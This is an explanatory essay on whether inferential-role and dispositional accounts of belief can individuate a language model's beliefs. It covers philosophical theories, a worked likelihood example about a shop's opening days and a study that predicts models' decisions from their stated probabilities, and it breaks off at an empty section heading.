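# Whether behavioural inferential profiles can individuate a language model's beliefs

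## Beliefs, commitments and inferential roles

An inferential profile of a language model is a record of how the model reasons about a claim: what it infers from the claim, what leads it to infer the claim, what it treats as ruling the claim out, and whether it relies on the claim without being asked about it. The idea comes from theories in the philosophy of language and mind on which a sentence or thought gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. If such a theory is right, a good enough profile might settle what a model believes without anyone having to trust the model's own reports.

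Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has when they take something to be the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers now treat it as an attitude toward a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so an English speaker and a German speaker can believe the same thing. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word-fragment of a text, and its answers vary with the wording of the prompt and with the random sampling that turns its predictions into text.

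A model says in one conversation that a bridge is closed. In another conversation that afternoon, a user asks for the quickest way to the hospital, and the model plans a route over the bridge. The model may believe that the bridge is closed but not have used that belief in planning the route. It may believe that the bridge is open, and have only been echoing something in the prompt when it said otherwise. It may believe something slightly different, such as that the bridge is closed to lorries. Or it may have nothing worth calling a belief about the bridge, or about anything.

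### Three questions about the bridge

The most general dispute is whether a language model has beliefs at all. Millière and Buckner survey a wide range of positions. At one end, sceptics hold that attributing beliefs to a model is a category error that comes from treating machines as people. Milder sceptics keep such talk as a useful fiction. At the other end, Cappelen and Dever argue that anyone who grants that a model answers questions has already granted that it has the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models contain states that represent the world, but leave open whether these states amount to beliefs. One reason for doubt is that a model's outputs are unstable across prompts.

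Even if we grant that language models have beliefs, we must still find out whether a particular model believes that a particular bridge is closed. The model might have firm beliefs about the capital of France and none about the bridge.

A further question is what makes a state the belief that p and not the belief that q. Suppose that some state of the model keeps most of its routes off the bridge. That state could be the belief that the bridge is closed or the belief that it is unsafe, since either would have much the same effect on route planning. But a city may close a sound bridge for a marathon, and an unsafe bridge may stay open for years before anybody inspects it. News that the barriers have come down is a reason to drop only the belief about closure, and a clean engineering report is a reason to drop only the belief about safety. The two beliefs differ in content, which is what a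 belief represents as being the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* separates content from attitude on the ground that a person can believe many different things, and can also fear or hope for the same thing that someone else believes.

To individuate a belief is to settle which belief a state is and when two states are the same belief. "Individuate" can mean either to identify something or to make it the thing it is, and the method looks quite different under each sense. A fingerprint individuates a burglar only in the first sense, since it shows who he is but he would be the same man with scarred fingertips. The order and relative pitch of the notes in a melody individuate it in both senses, because they allow a listener to recognise the tune and also make it that tune.

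Almost all philosophers accept that a disposition to act as though p is good evidence of believing p. They disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about whether having the disposition amounts to believing p or is only an outward sign of it. Representationalists take the second view, because they hold that a believer must have an inner representation with the right content, stored and ready for use. Dispositionalists reply with cases like that of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and follows American football. It seems natural to credit Rudolfo with the belief that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is inside his head.

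If a model's inferences are only a sign of what it believes, a researcher with a complete inferential profile could still attribute the wrong belief to it. That error is impossible if the belief consists in the pattern of inferences, but a researcher who has tried forty prompts has seen only a small sample of that pattern and can easily misjudge the rest.

### The parrot and the speaker

Robert Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, gives a reason to think that inference has much to do with content. He compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but reliability is not enough for having a concept, since iron reliably rusts in damp conditions and has no concept of water. The person can also use the sentence in inferences. She takes "That's scarlet" as a reason for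 "That's red", and "That's red" as a reason for "That's coloured", and she treats "That's green" as ruling out "That's red". Brandom, developing an idea of the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, observes that the noise has no such connections for the parrot.

The inferential role of a sentence or thought is its place in reasoning, which includes what counts as a reason for it, what it is a reason for, and what it excludes. Brandom identifies content with this role and traces the idea to the logician Gottlob Frege. In 1879, Frege proposed that two judgments have the same content if and only if the same conclusions follow from each when it is combined with any given set of further premises. In his example, "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" passes this test when paired with its own passive form, which makes the Persians the subject. "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge is unsafe" fail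 it because, if we add the premise that nobody may drive over a closed bridge, only the first lets us conclude that nobody may drive over this one.

The test can separate beliefs about the same thing. Table salt is sodium chloride, yet a person who knows both names may accept that table salt dissolves but not that sodium chloride does. The two sentences have the same content if content depends only on what the words refer to, but an inferential theory gives them different contents because they play different roles in that person's reasoning. Distinguishing beliefs this finely makes content depend on a great many inferences at once, and this holism threatens the whole method.

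A language model that works on text alone has the reverse of the parrot's deficiency. It will readily complete an inference from "scarlet" to "red", but it has never responded to a red thing. Brandom thinks that content about the observable world needs both reliable responses and inferential connections. Other versions of the theory require only moves from sentence to sentence. Even on those versions, as Millière and Buckner point out, one can still ask whether the statistical regularities a model learns amount to inferential roles or merely simulate them.

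### Commitment and entitlement

Brandom describes the speaker's side of the contrast in terms of commitment and entitlement. A commitment is a claim that a speaker has undertaken to stand by, together with what follows from it. If a speaker claims that the yacht *John B.* is in the harbour, a listener who believes that all the yachts there are sloops will count her as committed to its being a sloop, whether or not she realises it. A speaker is entitled to a commitment when she has adequate reason for it. A red sky at sunset can entitle a sailor to predict fine weather without committing him to the prediction, since he may also have noticed a falling barometer.

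Brandom calls two claims incompatible when commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. For example, someone can say that she will be in her office all day tomorrow and also that she will drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon. She is then committed to both claims but entitled to neither.

The bridge case fits this description if the route counts as a claim that cars can cross. The model then has incompatible commitments, and we can state the fault exactly without first deciding which of the two it really believes. Brandom's example is a microbiologist who concludes from a patient's symptoms that a bacterium is *E. coli*, and then sees it turn purple under a stain that *E. coli* should not hold. Given what her claims mean, she cannot consistently keep both, but their meanings don't determine whether she should doubt the evidence from the symptoms or from the stain.

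Applying this to a model raises two problems. First, incompatible commitments have to belong to one speaker. A microbiologist clearly counts as one speaker, but this is much less clear for a model that may carry nothing over from one conversation to the next. Second, a commitment is not automatically a belief. Brandom (2018) equates the commitments a person undertakes in making claims with the beliefs she expresses in sincere assertions, but it is hard to say what sincerity would be in a system that also writes fiction on request.

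### What a thinker would infer and what it ought to infer

What "follows" from a claim can mean either the inferences that a thinker is disposed to make or the inferences that it ought to make. Two theories of content differ over which of these determines content, so a researcher would interpret the same profile differently under each theory.

On the dispositional theory, the content of a thinker's thoughts is fixed by the inferences it is disposed to make, including those it would make in circumstances that never arise. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, starts with everything that could cause a thought or that the thought could cause, then excludes whatever is irrelevant to meaning, such as any effect of happy thoughts on the immune system. The theory suits the study of models because an experimenter can change one sentence of a prompt and run the model again, whereas a person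 cannot be returned to an earlier state and retested. The theory has difficulty with inconsistent beliefs, because a thinker cannot be in two states at once if those states are defined partly by causing incompatible behaviour. Brandom complains that causal theories avoid this problem only through ad hoc repairs, either splitting the thinker into consistent parts or retreating to the claim that a belief makes certain behaviour more likely. The complaint has less force when the theory is applied to a language model, because the model's outputs are drawn from a probability distribution and one would expect a merely statistical link between state and behaviour.

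Normative inferentialism ties content to the inferences a thinker ought to make, which go well beyond those of formal logic. *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning* (Brandom 2016) gives the standard example of inferring from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. The inference is good because of what "west" and "east" mean, and it needs no hidden premise to make it valid. Anyone who uses a word endorses the inference from the circumstances in which it properly applies to the consequences of applying it. A model that plans a route over a bridge it has called closed has therefore made a mistake about a closed bridge, rather than given "closed" a laxer meaning. This is an advantage over the dispositional theory, which has to find another way to distinguish a thinker who reasons badly with a concept from one who has a different concept. But the normative theory has to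 explain where the norms come from, and Brandom denies that behaviour alone fixes them. Their nature is also in dispute. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that commitment and entitlement cannot be analogous to obligation and permission, as Brandom claims, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all.

### Accounts that start from behaviour

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel starts from the believer rather than from the meaning of sentences. On his account, developed in Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, and in later work, to believe something is to have a characteristic pattern of dispositions to act and speak, to draw conclusions and form intentions, and to have conscious experiences such as surprise. A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will avoid buying them, think a little less of a friend who wears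 them, and perhaps put them on to repel a suitor. Nothing more is needed for belief, provided the pattern is robust, so the pattern constitutes the belief.

Since it is uncertain whether any machine has experiences, Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, introduces "belief*", with an asterisk, for the pattern without its conscious part. A delivery robot could believe* that a pavement is closed for construction. For a language model he lists five conditions, which in the bridge case would run as follows:

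- asked directly, the model consistently answers that the bridge is closed;
- it often brings the closure in when the closure bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies the closure or its obvious consequences, and rarely professes ignorance of them;
- it commonly draws those consequences when they matter to what it is about to write;
- all this stays fairly stable until new evidence arrives.

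The model that answers "closed" and then sends a driver over the bridge does well on direct questions but badly when it has to use the information. Schwitzgebel found similar trouble in March 2025, when he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, worked through the atomic numbers, and then changed its answer to cobalt. He thought "belief" a fair description for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, and he recommends asking only whether an ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand. His account also allows for in-between cases, in which a thinker has only part of the pattern. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) rejects the claim that allowing for such cases gives his view an advantage over representationalism.

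Anyone who applies the five conditions must already know what the model's sentences mean, because the conditions refer to text "of similar content" and to what follows from the claim given the model's other beliefs*. The conditions help to decide whether a model believes* a claim that someone has picked out in advance, but they don't explain what gives a state that content. Theories of inferential role are meant to explain this.

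Interpretationism addresses belief and content together, holding that a system has the beliefs that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald apply it to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They stress that no particular neuron has to correspond to a belief and that the system need not be conscious or intelligent. An interpreter of the bridge model would test rival attributions against all of the model's behaviour. "It believes the bridge is closed to lorries" would gain support if the model sent cars over the bridge and lorries around it, and lose support if the type of vehicle made no difference.

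In Donald Davidson's version of the view, which Brandom discusses, interpreters match another speaker's sentences with their own by comparing what counts for and against each sentence, what it is evidence for, and what the speaker goes on to do. This is close to building an inferential profile. Brandom accepts that being interpretable in this way is the right criterion for whether a creature is rational, but he denies that it explains what rationality is, because a mapping that preserves good inferences does not explain what makes them inferences at all.

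## How an inferential profile is built from a model's answers

Unlike Davidson's interpreter, who has to work with whatever a speaker happens to say, a researcher studying a language model can choose the questions, ask each one in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers do not affect the response, and repeat it a hundred times. Theories of inferential role give little help with choosing the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's theory suits language models, but they base their argument mostly on how the models work and accept that their claims still need empirical support. Consistency tests that machine-learning researchers devised for other purposes supply most of the parts of a procedure for building a profile.

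### Choosing the questions

Suppose a model writes that a shop "opens on Sunday". The sentence could express a belief about every Sunday, or only about this coming Sunday, as when a shop opens specially before Christmas. The researcher should write down both possible beliefs before asking anything else, because a question helps only if the two beliefs would lead to different answers.

The next step is to put the claim to the model directly, in several wordings. If the model says yes to both "Does the shop open on Sunday?" and "Is the shop shut on Sunday?", neither answer is good evidence of what it believes. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, treated agreement across paraphrases as one mark of belief, and the small models they tested scored under 70% on it. "Is the shop open on Sundays?" would not count as a paraphrase here, because it is about the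 shop's regular hours rather than a particular Sunday.

The next questions are about what supports the claim, what follows from it and what it excludes. Block (1986) illustrates how these are related by considering how a thinker must reason with the sentence "If Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal" for its "if" to mean what it should. A thinker who accepts this sentence and also accepts that Felix is a cat will tend to conclude that Felix is an animal. One who accepts the sentence and that Felix is not an animal will tend to conclude that he is not a cat. A thinker who wonders whether Felix is an animal will tend to check whether he is a cat. These tendencies correspond, in order, to the questions about the shop: what the claim means for a customer next month, what would show it to be wrong, and what one would check to find out whether it is true.

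A model that answers yes to everything would pass a test made up only of consequences, so the list needs controls. Hase and colleagues give an example set for the claim that a viper is a vertebrate. "Vipers are vertebrates" is the paraphrase and "A viper has a brain" is the consequence. "A viper is venomous" concerns the same animal but is logically independent of the claim, and "Chile is a country" is unrelated. They wanted to know whether changing a model's answer to the main claim also changed its answers about the consequences, without changing its answers about the independent and unrelated claims. Independent claims can serve a similar purpose in a profile. The model's answer about whether the shop sells fish should not change when it is asked to suppose that the shop opens every Sunday.

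The viper example also shows how easily a tester can mistake a difference in belief for an error in reasoning. "A viper has a brain" follows from "A viper is a vertebrate" only if vertebrates have brains. This is an auxiliary belief, one that a thinker needs to get from one claim to another. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, address the problem by asking about the auxiliary belief too. They ask whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. They count the last answer as a test of coherence only if the model says yes to the first two questions. A model that believes the shop opens every Sunday may likewise deny that it will open on a Sunday that falls on Christmas Day, and its reasoning is sound if it also believes that shops close at Christmas.

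All these questions mention the claim or something close to it. A profile also needs tasks in which the claim is an unstated premise. Suppose a model is asked to plan four weeks of errands. If it believes the shop opens every Sunday, it can schedule a trip there on any of the four Sundays, but if it believes only that the shop opens this Sunday, it should use just the first. However, different causes can produce the same plan. A model that puts all the shopping on Saturdays may believe the shop is shut on Sundays, or it may put shopping early in any weekend.

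Ward and colleagues' test of intention suggests a remedy. In their example, a user reports a heart attack and the model advises calling an ambulance. If the model changes its advice when the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, it intended to get an ambulance called. The researcher can similarly add a line to the errands task saying that the shop opens every Sunday. If the model still plans the shopping for Saturdays, its original plan was no evidence of a belief about the shop.

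The last step in collecting answers is repetition, either by drawing many answers to the same prompt or by varying the prompt's user, language or task. In their belief experiments, Ward and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' answers, treated the models as deterministic, and drew repeated samples of questions instead. This takes little compute, but it hides the difference between a model that would answer yes 51 times in a hundred and one that would answer yes 99 times. Ward and colleagues also warn that consistency in answering questions may not carry over to other contexts.

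The researcher must record only what bears on the model's inferences, which usually excludes the length, tone and layout of a reply. Block would also exclude speed, since one person may take longer than another to reason from x to y even though both mean the same things by x and y.

### Two ways to write the profile down

Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, represents the role of a sentence as an ordered pair: the set of inferences to the sentence and the set of inferences from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the concept of a vixen as an example. For "x is a vixen", the first set includes the inference from "x is a female fox", and the second includes the inference to "x is a mammal". Exclusions need no third set, because one can write them as inferences to a negation, such as from "x is a vixen" to "x is not a dog". Block notes that on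 many views both sets are infinite, so a researcher can record only a sample of them.

The pair records only whether a thinker makes an inference, but a language model's answers come in degrees. The probabilistic version in the philosopher Hartry Field's "Logic, Meaning and Conceptual Role" (1977) suits them better. As Block describes it, Field defines a sentence's role by its probability conditional on each of the other sentences, where the probabilities are a thinker's degrees of belief. Field used this to state when two sentences have the same role for one thinker.

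A role of this kind is a function that takes any other sentence and returns a probability. In Block's example, most snakes are harmless, so "This snake is dangerous" has a low probability, but its probability is high given "This is rattling". The low probability alone would not distinguish the sentence from other unlikely claims about the snake. The function also includes the increase given rattling, which shows how the sentence fits into the thinker's reasoning.

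For a thinker whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, inferences to a claim and inferences from it constrain each other. If p is the claim and r is some other sentence, Bayes' theorem gives

P(r | p) = P(p | r) × P(r) / P(p).

Let p be "The shop opens this Sunday" and r be "The shop's car park will be full this Sunday". Suppose a model gives p a probability of 0.5 and r a probability of 0.25, and gives p a probability of 0.9 if r is true. It should then give r a probability of 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.45 if p is true. If it gives 0.1 instead, its inferences in the two directions are inconsistent. Block's pair can still record these inferences because its two sets need not agree, whereas Field's function assumes that the model's probabilities are coherent, which they may not be.

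This function, too, can describe either what a thinker would infer or what it ought to infer. Dietz presents Field's conceptual roles as constraints on reasonable degrees of belief, so a logical truth, for instance, must receive the maximum. A profile records what a model actually does, including its mistakes. Block leaves the choice open. An ideal Bayesian reasoner needs an enormous number of conditional probabilities. Block cites Gilbert Harman's calculation that thirty pieces of evidence require a billion, roughly the number of ways thirty sentences can each be true or false. But an account that stays close to actual practice may have to count the gambler's fallacy as part of what people mean.

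Researchers can ask only a limited number of questions, so the choice of sentences matters. Block points out that the Bayesian account takes new hypotheses as given and cannot represent the reasoning that produces them. A fixed list of sentences has the same weakness, because someone who meets evidence against a hypothesis often moves to a variant that isn't on the list. A researcher who asks only yes-or-no questions about "every Sunday" and "this Sunday" will miss the answer that the shop opens on Sundays in summer. Open questions, such as "What are the shop's hours?", allow that answer but are harder to score.

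The easiest ways to get a probability from a model are to read off the probability that its next word is "yes", or to count how often it says yes over many samples. Both measure how likely the model is to produce the word, so if it tends to say yes to any polite question, the figure will be high whatever it believes about the shop.

### Supposing a claim and relying on it

The answers collected so far make up two parts of the profile. The conditional part shows what the model infers when it supposes that p. Edgington (1986) describes supposing as taking something that may be true for all we know and considering what else would be, or would probably be, the case given that supposition. The unconditional part shows whether the model uses p when nobody has mentioned it.

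The conditional part of the profile bears on content. Someone who is sure that a shop closes on Sundays can still work out that if it opened on Sundays, the owner would need staff and the bakery would have to deliver that day. These inferences show that she understands the claim, but they are no evidence that she believes it. For that, we need to see what she does unprompted, such as whether she goes there to shop on a Sunday.

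Without the conditional part, though, we could not tell from reliance what the thinker relies on. A model that sends a visitor to the shop this Sunday may believe that the shop opens every Sunday or only that it opens this Sunday. To choose between these, we need to know what each belief would lead the model to do in other cases, which we can learn by having it reason under each supposition. The researcher asks the model to suppose that the shop opens every Sunday, asks it a yes-or-no question fifty times and counts the yeses, then does the same for "this Sunday". The resulting rates reflect the model's other beliefs, such as those about Christmas closures, which the researcher would otherwise have to guess. Finally, the researcher asks the question without any supposition and checks which set of rates the answers resemble.

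The grammar of a supposition can change what follows from it. Suppose a notice on a shop's door said that the shop would be shut last Sunday. Two inferences are then sensible: "If the shop opened last Sunday, the notice was wrong" and "If the shop had opened last Sunday, the notice would have said so". The first is about what else must be true if the shop did in fact open, while the second takes it that the shop stayed shut and is about what would have been different had it opened. Field's conditional probabilities correspond more naturally to the first form, and a profile that mixes the two will seem to show contradictions where there are none.

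### The shop on Sunday

Comparing rival beliefs takes a small calculation. The table below uses invented numbers for the probability that a model with each belief would answer yes.

| Question | "Every Sunday" | "This Sunday" | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the shop open on Sunday? | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Should the permanent sign on its door list Sunday hours? | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
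| Could a customer who is away this weekend shop there the Sunday after? | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |

The likelihood of the answers under each belief is the probability that a model with that belief would give those answers. For "every Sunday" it is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0855, and for "this Sunday" it is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.228. The last factor in each product is the chance of a no. The answers therefore favour "this Sunday" by a ratio of about 2.7.

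The direct question doesn't change that ratio, however often it is asked, because a yes is equally likely under both beliefs. The answer about the sign favours "every Sunday" by three to one, but the answer about the following Sunday outweighs it, favouring "this Sunday" by eight to one.

A ratio of 2.7 is weak evidence. Shops that open on a Sunday usually do so every week, so a researcher might have begun by thinking the belief about every Sunday four times as likely as its rival. After seeing the answers, she should still think it about one and a half times as likely. The calculation also ranks only the beliefs that someone has thought to include. Suppose we add the belief that the shop opens every Sunday except the next but one, when it closes for stocktaking. A model with this belief might answer yes with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1. The likelihood of the observed answers is then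 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77, which is more than three times the figure for "this Sunday". Answers that seemed slightly confused may therefore have come from a model that was well informed about the shop's opening days.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the belief, each answer is independent of the others. Answers from a single conversation break this assumption, since a model that has just recommended a permanent sign may go on to defend it. Repeated samples of one prompt break it more badly. If the researcher asks the third question twenty times, gets six yeses and fourteen noes, and treats them as independent evidence, they favour "this Sunday" by more than 500 million to one. That ratio is absurd because the model may have inferred from the customer's being away that the shop was far from home, and all twenty answers would then share that misunderstanding. A new question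 about a different Sunday would be better evidence than another twenty samples.

### Where the procedure breaks

The conditional part of the profile depends on the model actually supposing what the prompt asks it to suppose. But "Suppose the shop opens every Sunday" is also an instruction, and a model trained to follow instructions may just keep its answers consistent with that sentence, without working out what else would be the case. It will do well on questions that nearly repeat the premise and badly on ones that need an auxiliary belief, such as whether the owner can still play in a football league that meets on Sundays. The opposite failure is to treat the supposition as new information. A model that does this draws the right consequences but keeps relying on the premise after the user has asked it to set the premise aside. Asking about remote consequences helps to detect the first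 failure, and withdrawing the premise before a final question helps to detect the second. Neither check is conclusive, because a model may also miss a remote consequence by reasoning poorly.

A deeper difficulty is that the answers themselves need interpreting. Block recalls the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who says "57 + 65 = 5". She may be adding badly, or she may be correctly reporting the value of a different function, one that matches addition except that it gives 5 for those two numbers. The model's "no" to the third question about the shop is ambiguous in the same way. It is a mistake if the model believes that the shop opens every Sunday, but a correct inference if its belief is only about this Sunday. The 0.1 in the calculation allows for such mistakes, and the researcher has to choose its size.

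One reply to Kripke appeals to the speaker's dispositions to correct her earlier answers. A researcher can test for these in a model by asking it to check its answer about the following Sunday. Block reports that others doubt this reply solves the problem, since two people who mean different functions might have all the same dispositions to correct themselves. With a model, the request to check may also suggest that the answer was wrong.

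Words can also change meaning between contexts. Block imagines moving to a place where people have swapped the meanings of "chair" and "chase". A newcomer who adopts the local usage in speech but still thinks in her old dialect will say "chair" when she is thinking of a chase. Something similar can happen with a model if a user has set up a rota in which "Sunday" names a shift. The model's answers about "Sunday" still have a proper inferential role, but a researcher who hasn't read the whole conversation will assign them to the wrong belief.

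Fixed options make a model's answers easy to count but don't resolve these ambiguities. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions limit what a model can express and may miss the nuances of its beliefs. A model that would have written "Yes, until January" has to choose between yes and no. If the model can write freely, someone must decide whether "Normally, but ring first" counts as a yes, and that decision draws on their own view of what the claim implies.

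Finally, a model may make an inference in one direction only. This is often correct, since being a vixen implies being a mammal and not the reverse. But it is inconsistent to accept that every vertebrate has a brain and refuse to conclude that something without a brain is not a vertebrate. Hase and colleagues included such contrapositives in their consistency tests. More surprisingly, models can fail to reverse plain identities. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that ran from B to A, a failure they called the "reversal curse". The same kind of model could usually make the reversal when the sentence was in the prompt.

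The result concerned models from 2023, so a researcher who profiles a later model should test both directions again. If the pattern appears, the conditional part of the profile will look normal, because the prompt supplies the premise, but the unconditional part will depend on which part of the fact the question starts from. For example, the model may readily answer "every Sunday" when asked when a particular shop opens, but fail to name the shop when asked which one in the town opens every Sunday.

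## Whether one belief explains a model's answers across contexts

The calculation about the shop assumed that one belief lay behind all three of the model's answers. If the answers had no common source, the calculation compared two beliefs that the model did not have. Smolin and Wilder (2026) test this assumption in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They ask a model many questions about the same case, estimate from some of its answers how strongly it believes a certain claim, and check whether that estimate predicts the other answers.

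### Sixteen questions about each case

The cases come from three domains. In the first, the prompt describes a patient from a US health survey, with details such as age, body mass index and salt intake, and the claim is that the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. Here the claim is that a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, the prompt describes a social-science experiment, and the claim is that the average result was higher in one condition than in the other.

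The researchers took 500 cases from each domain and wrote sixteen prompts for each case. Three prompts ask how likely the claim is: one wants a number, one a choice between "very unlikely" and "very likely" with three steps in between, and one a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen ask for a yes-or-no decision. One of these simply asks whether to screen the patient or, in Werewolf, whether to vote the player out. The remaining twelve also tell the model when a yes is appropriate, and they do so in three ways:

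- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one;
- accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

Anyone who wants the best average result should switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three framings. If the patient has the disease with probability p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 0.2. Smolin and Wilder also wrote versions of each framing with thresholds of 5%, 10% and about 33%. Every prompt repeats the description of the case and asks the model to reason before it answers, so the model can answer each one without having seen the others.

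### From the answers to a degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder call the model's degree of belief z. It runs from 0, where the model is sure that the claim is false, to 1, where it is sure that the claim is true. Nobody can observe z, so they need an assumption about how it affects the answers. For a yes-or-no decision a, where a = 1 is a yes, they assume that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0.

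The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a probability of 0.2, which is odds of one to four, has a logit of about −1.39. The researchers estimate α and β separately for each question. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when its degree of belief, z, satisfies logit(z) = −α/β. How sharply its answers switch around that point depends only on β.

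Suppose a model switches from no to yes at a degree of belief of 0.2, and β measures how steep the switch is. If β is 1, the model says yes 73% of the time when its degree of belief is 0.4 and 31% of the time when it is 0.1. If β is 5, it says yes 99% and 2% of the time. Smolin and Wilder found that the weaker models had shallow, noisy curves, like the one for β = 1, and that stronger models came closer to acting on a fixed threshold.

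They treat a stated probability as a random draw from the distribution Beta(zφ, (1−z)φ), which has an average of z and a scatter controlled by φ. If φ is 20 and z is 0.3, the stated probabilities will average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scatter is widest when z is 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. This pattern is reasonable to assume because *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reported a similar one when models judged the same event repeatedly, and people's judgments show it too. The assumption also gives z its scale, since the yes-or-no answers alone could show that the model has a stronger belief about one patient than about another, but not that either belief is 0.3.

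The last assumption is that the answers are independent of each other given z, so any dependence among the sixteen answers about a patient must come through z. If a model's bets about a patient depended on one thing and its stated probabilities on another, this account would predict them badly.

### Why the curve has to rise

The condition that β is above 0 means that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without some restriction of this kind, a single number could encode any behaviour. For example, we could write a model's thirteen decisions about a patient as a string of ones and zeros after a decimal point, as in 0.1011001110100. This number is between 0 and 1 and encodes all thirteen decisions, but it isn't a degree of belief in anything.

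Requiring the observer to predict unseen answers rules out this trick, because the observer would not know the missing digits. A pattern that is regular but unreasonable could still pass the test. For example, a model might recommend screening when z is very low or very high and refuse it in between. An observer could learn this pattern and predict the model well, but it would be odd to explain a recommendation to screen by saying that the model was nearly certain the patient was healthy.

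Wilder argues more generally, in an essay on the psychology of language models, that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences to the system. He sees no way to avoid measuring a model against some standard of how a rational agent would act. The method therefore combines two theories of content, one based on what a thinker would infer and the other on what it ought to infer. It uses what the model actually does, including its mistakes, but counts the model as having a belief only where its answers follow a pattern that a roughly rational agent could produce.

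### Predicting the remaining answers

For each model in each domain, Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and φ from most of the cases and held out a fifth for testing. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

They scored the predictions with a concordance index. Among pairs of patients to whom the model gave different answers, the index is the share that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For the most capable of the nine models, the index was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Small models scored much lower, and performance broadly followed a general ranking of model capability.

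Smolin and Wilder found that neither of two more flexible versions predicted detectably better than the simple version, in which z is a single number, over all 27 combinations of model and domain. In the first, z is a pair of numbers, because a model's decisions about a patient might depend both on how likely it thinks the disease is and on how much it thinks the patient would mind a test. In the second, the curve can bend freely as long as it keeps rising.

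They also tried to predict answers of a kind the observer had never seen. To do this they had to stop estimating α and β for each question, so they used one pair for all the questions and put in the threshold τ that the prompt's instructions imply:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

With this version, the researchers could learn from two of the three framings and predict the third, do the same with the three domains, or do both at once. For the most capable models, the rankings were still close to perfect, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models, accuracy fell well below its earlier level. Transfer is better evidence of belief than the first test. If a statistical rule captured only how a model answers questions about kidney patients, there would be no reason to expect it to predict votes in Werewolf. But someone who knows how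 strongly a person believes something can usually guess how that person will act on it in an unfamiliar setting.

For the best models, a single request for a numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together, so using sixteen prompts instead of one added little. A direct question therefore works better than the worry about models that say yes to anything would suggest, at least if the model reasons first and answers with a number. Direct questions worked markedly worse for weak models.

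### When a model applies the wrong threshold

Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance and then declines a bet that would gain two points if the event happens and lose one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any probability above a third. The model may still have a real belief about the event, because it may decline every such bet until its degree of belief reaches 70% and accept every one after that. In that case its bets depend on the same belief as its stated probabilities, but its threshold for betting is too high.

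Smolin and Wilder checked this by comparing the threshold in each prompt with the degree of belief at which the model switched. They plotted results for three models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. The two weaker models switched at different points depending on the framing, although the three framings are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. These models also often bet only when their degree of belief was above the threshold. Smolin and Wilder do not call this behaviour irrational, because a risk-averse person might act the same way. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, showed little difference between framings.

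The answers may agree because all sixteen prompts about a patient contain the same patient profile, and a competent reader will draw much the same conclusion from it every time. Similarly, two accountants who add up the same figures will agree without sharing a state of mind. If this fully explains the agreement, z measures how ill the patient appears from the profile, and capable models score well because they read the profile well. One could test this by predicting one model's decisions from another model's stated probabilities. If this worked almost as well as using the model's own probabilities, the agreement would be weak evidence of anything peculiar to either model. Attributing a belief is most useful when the model has misjudged the patient and makes the same misjudgment in its bet, its screening decision and its stated probability.

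### Studies that find incoherence

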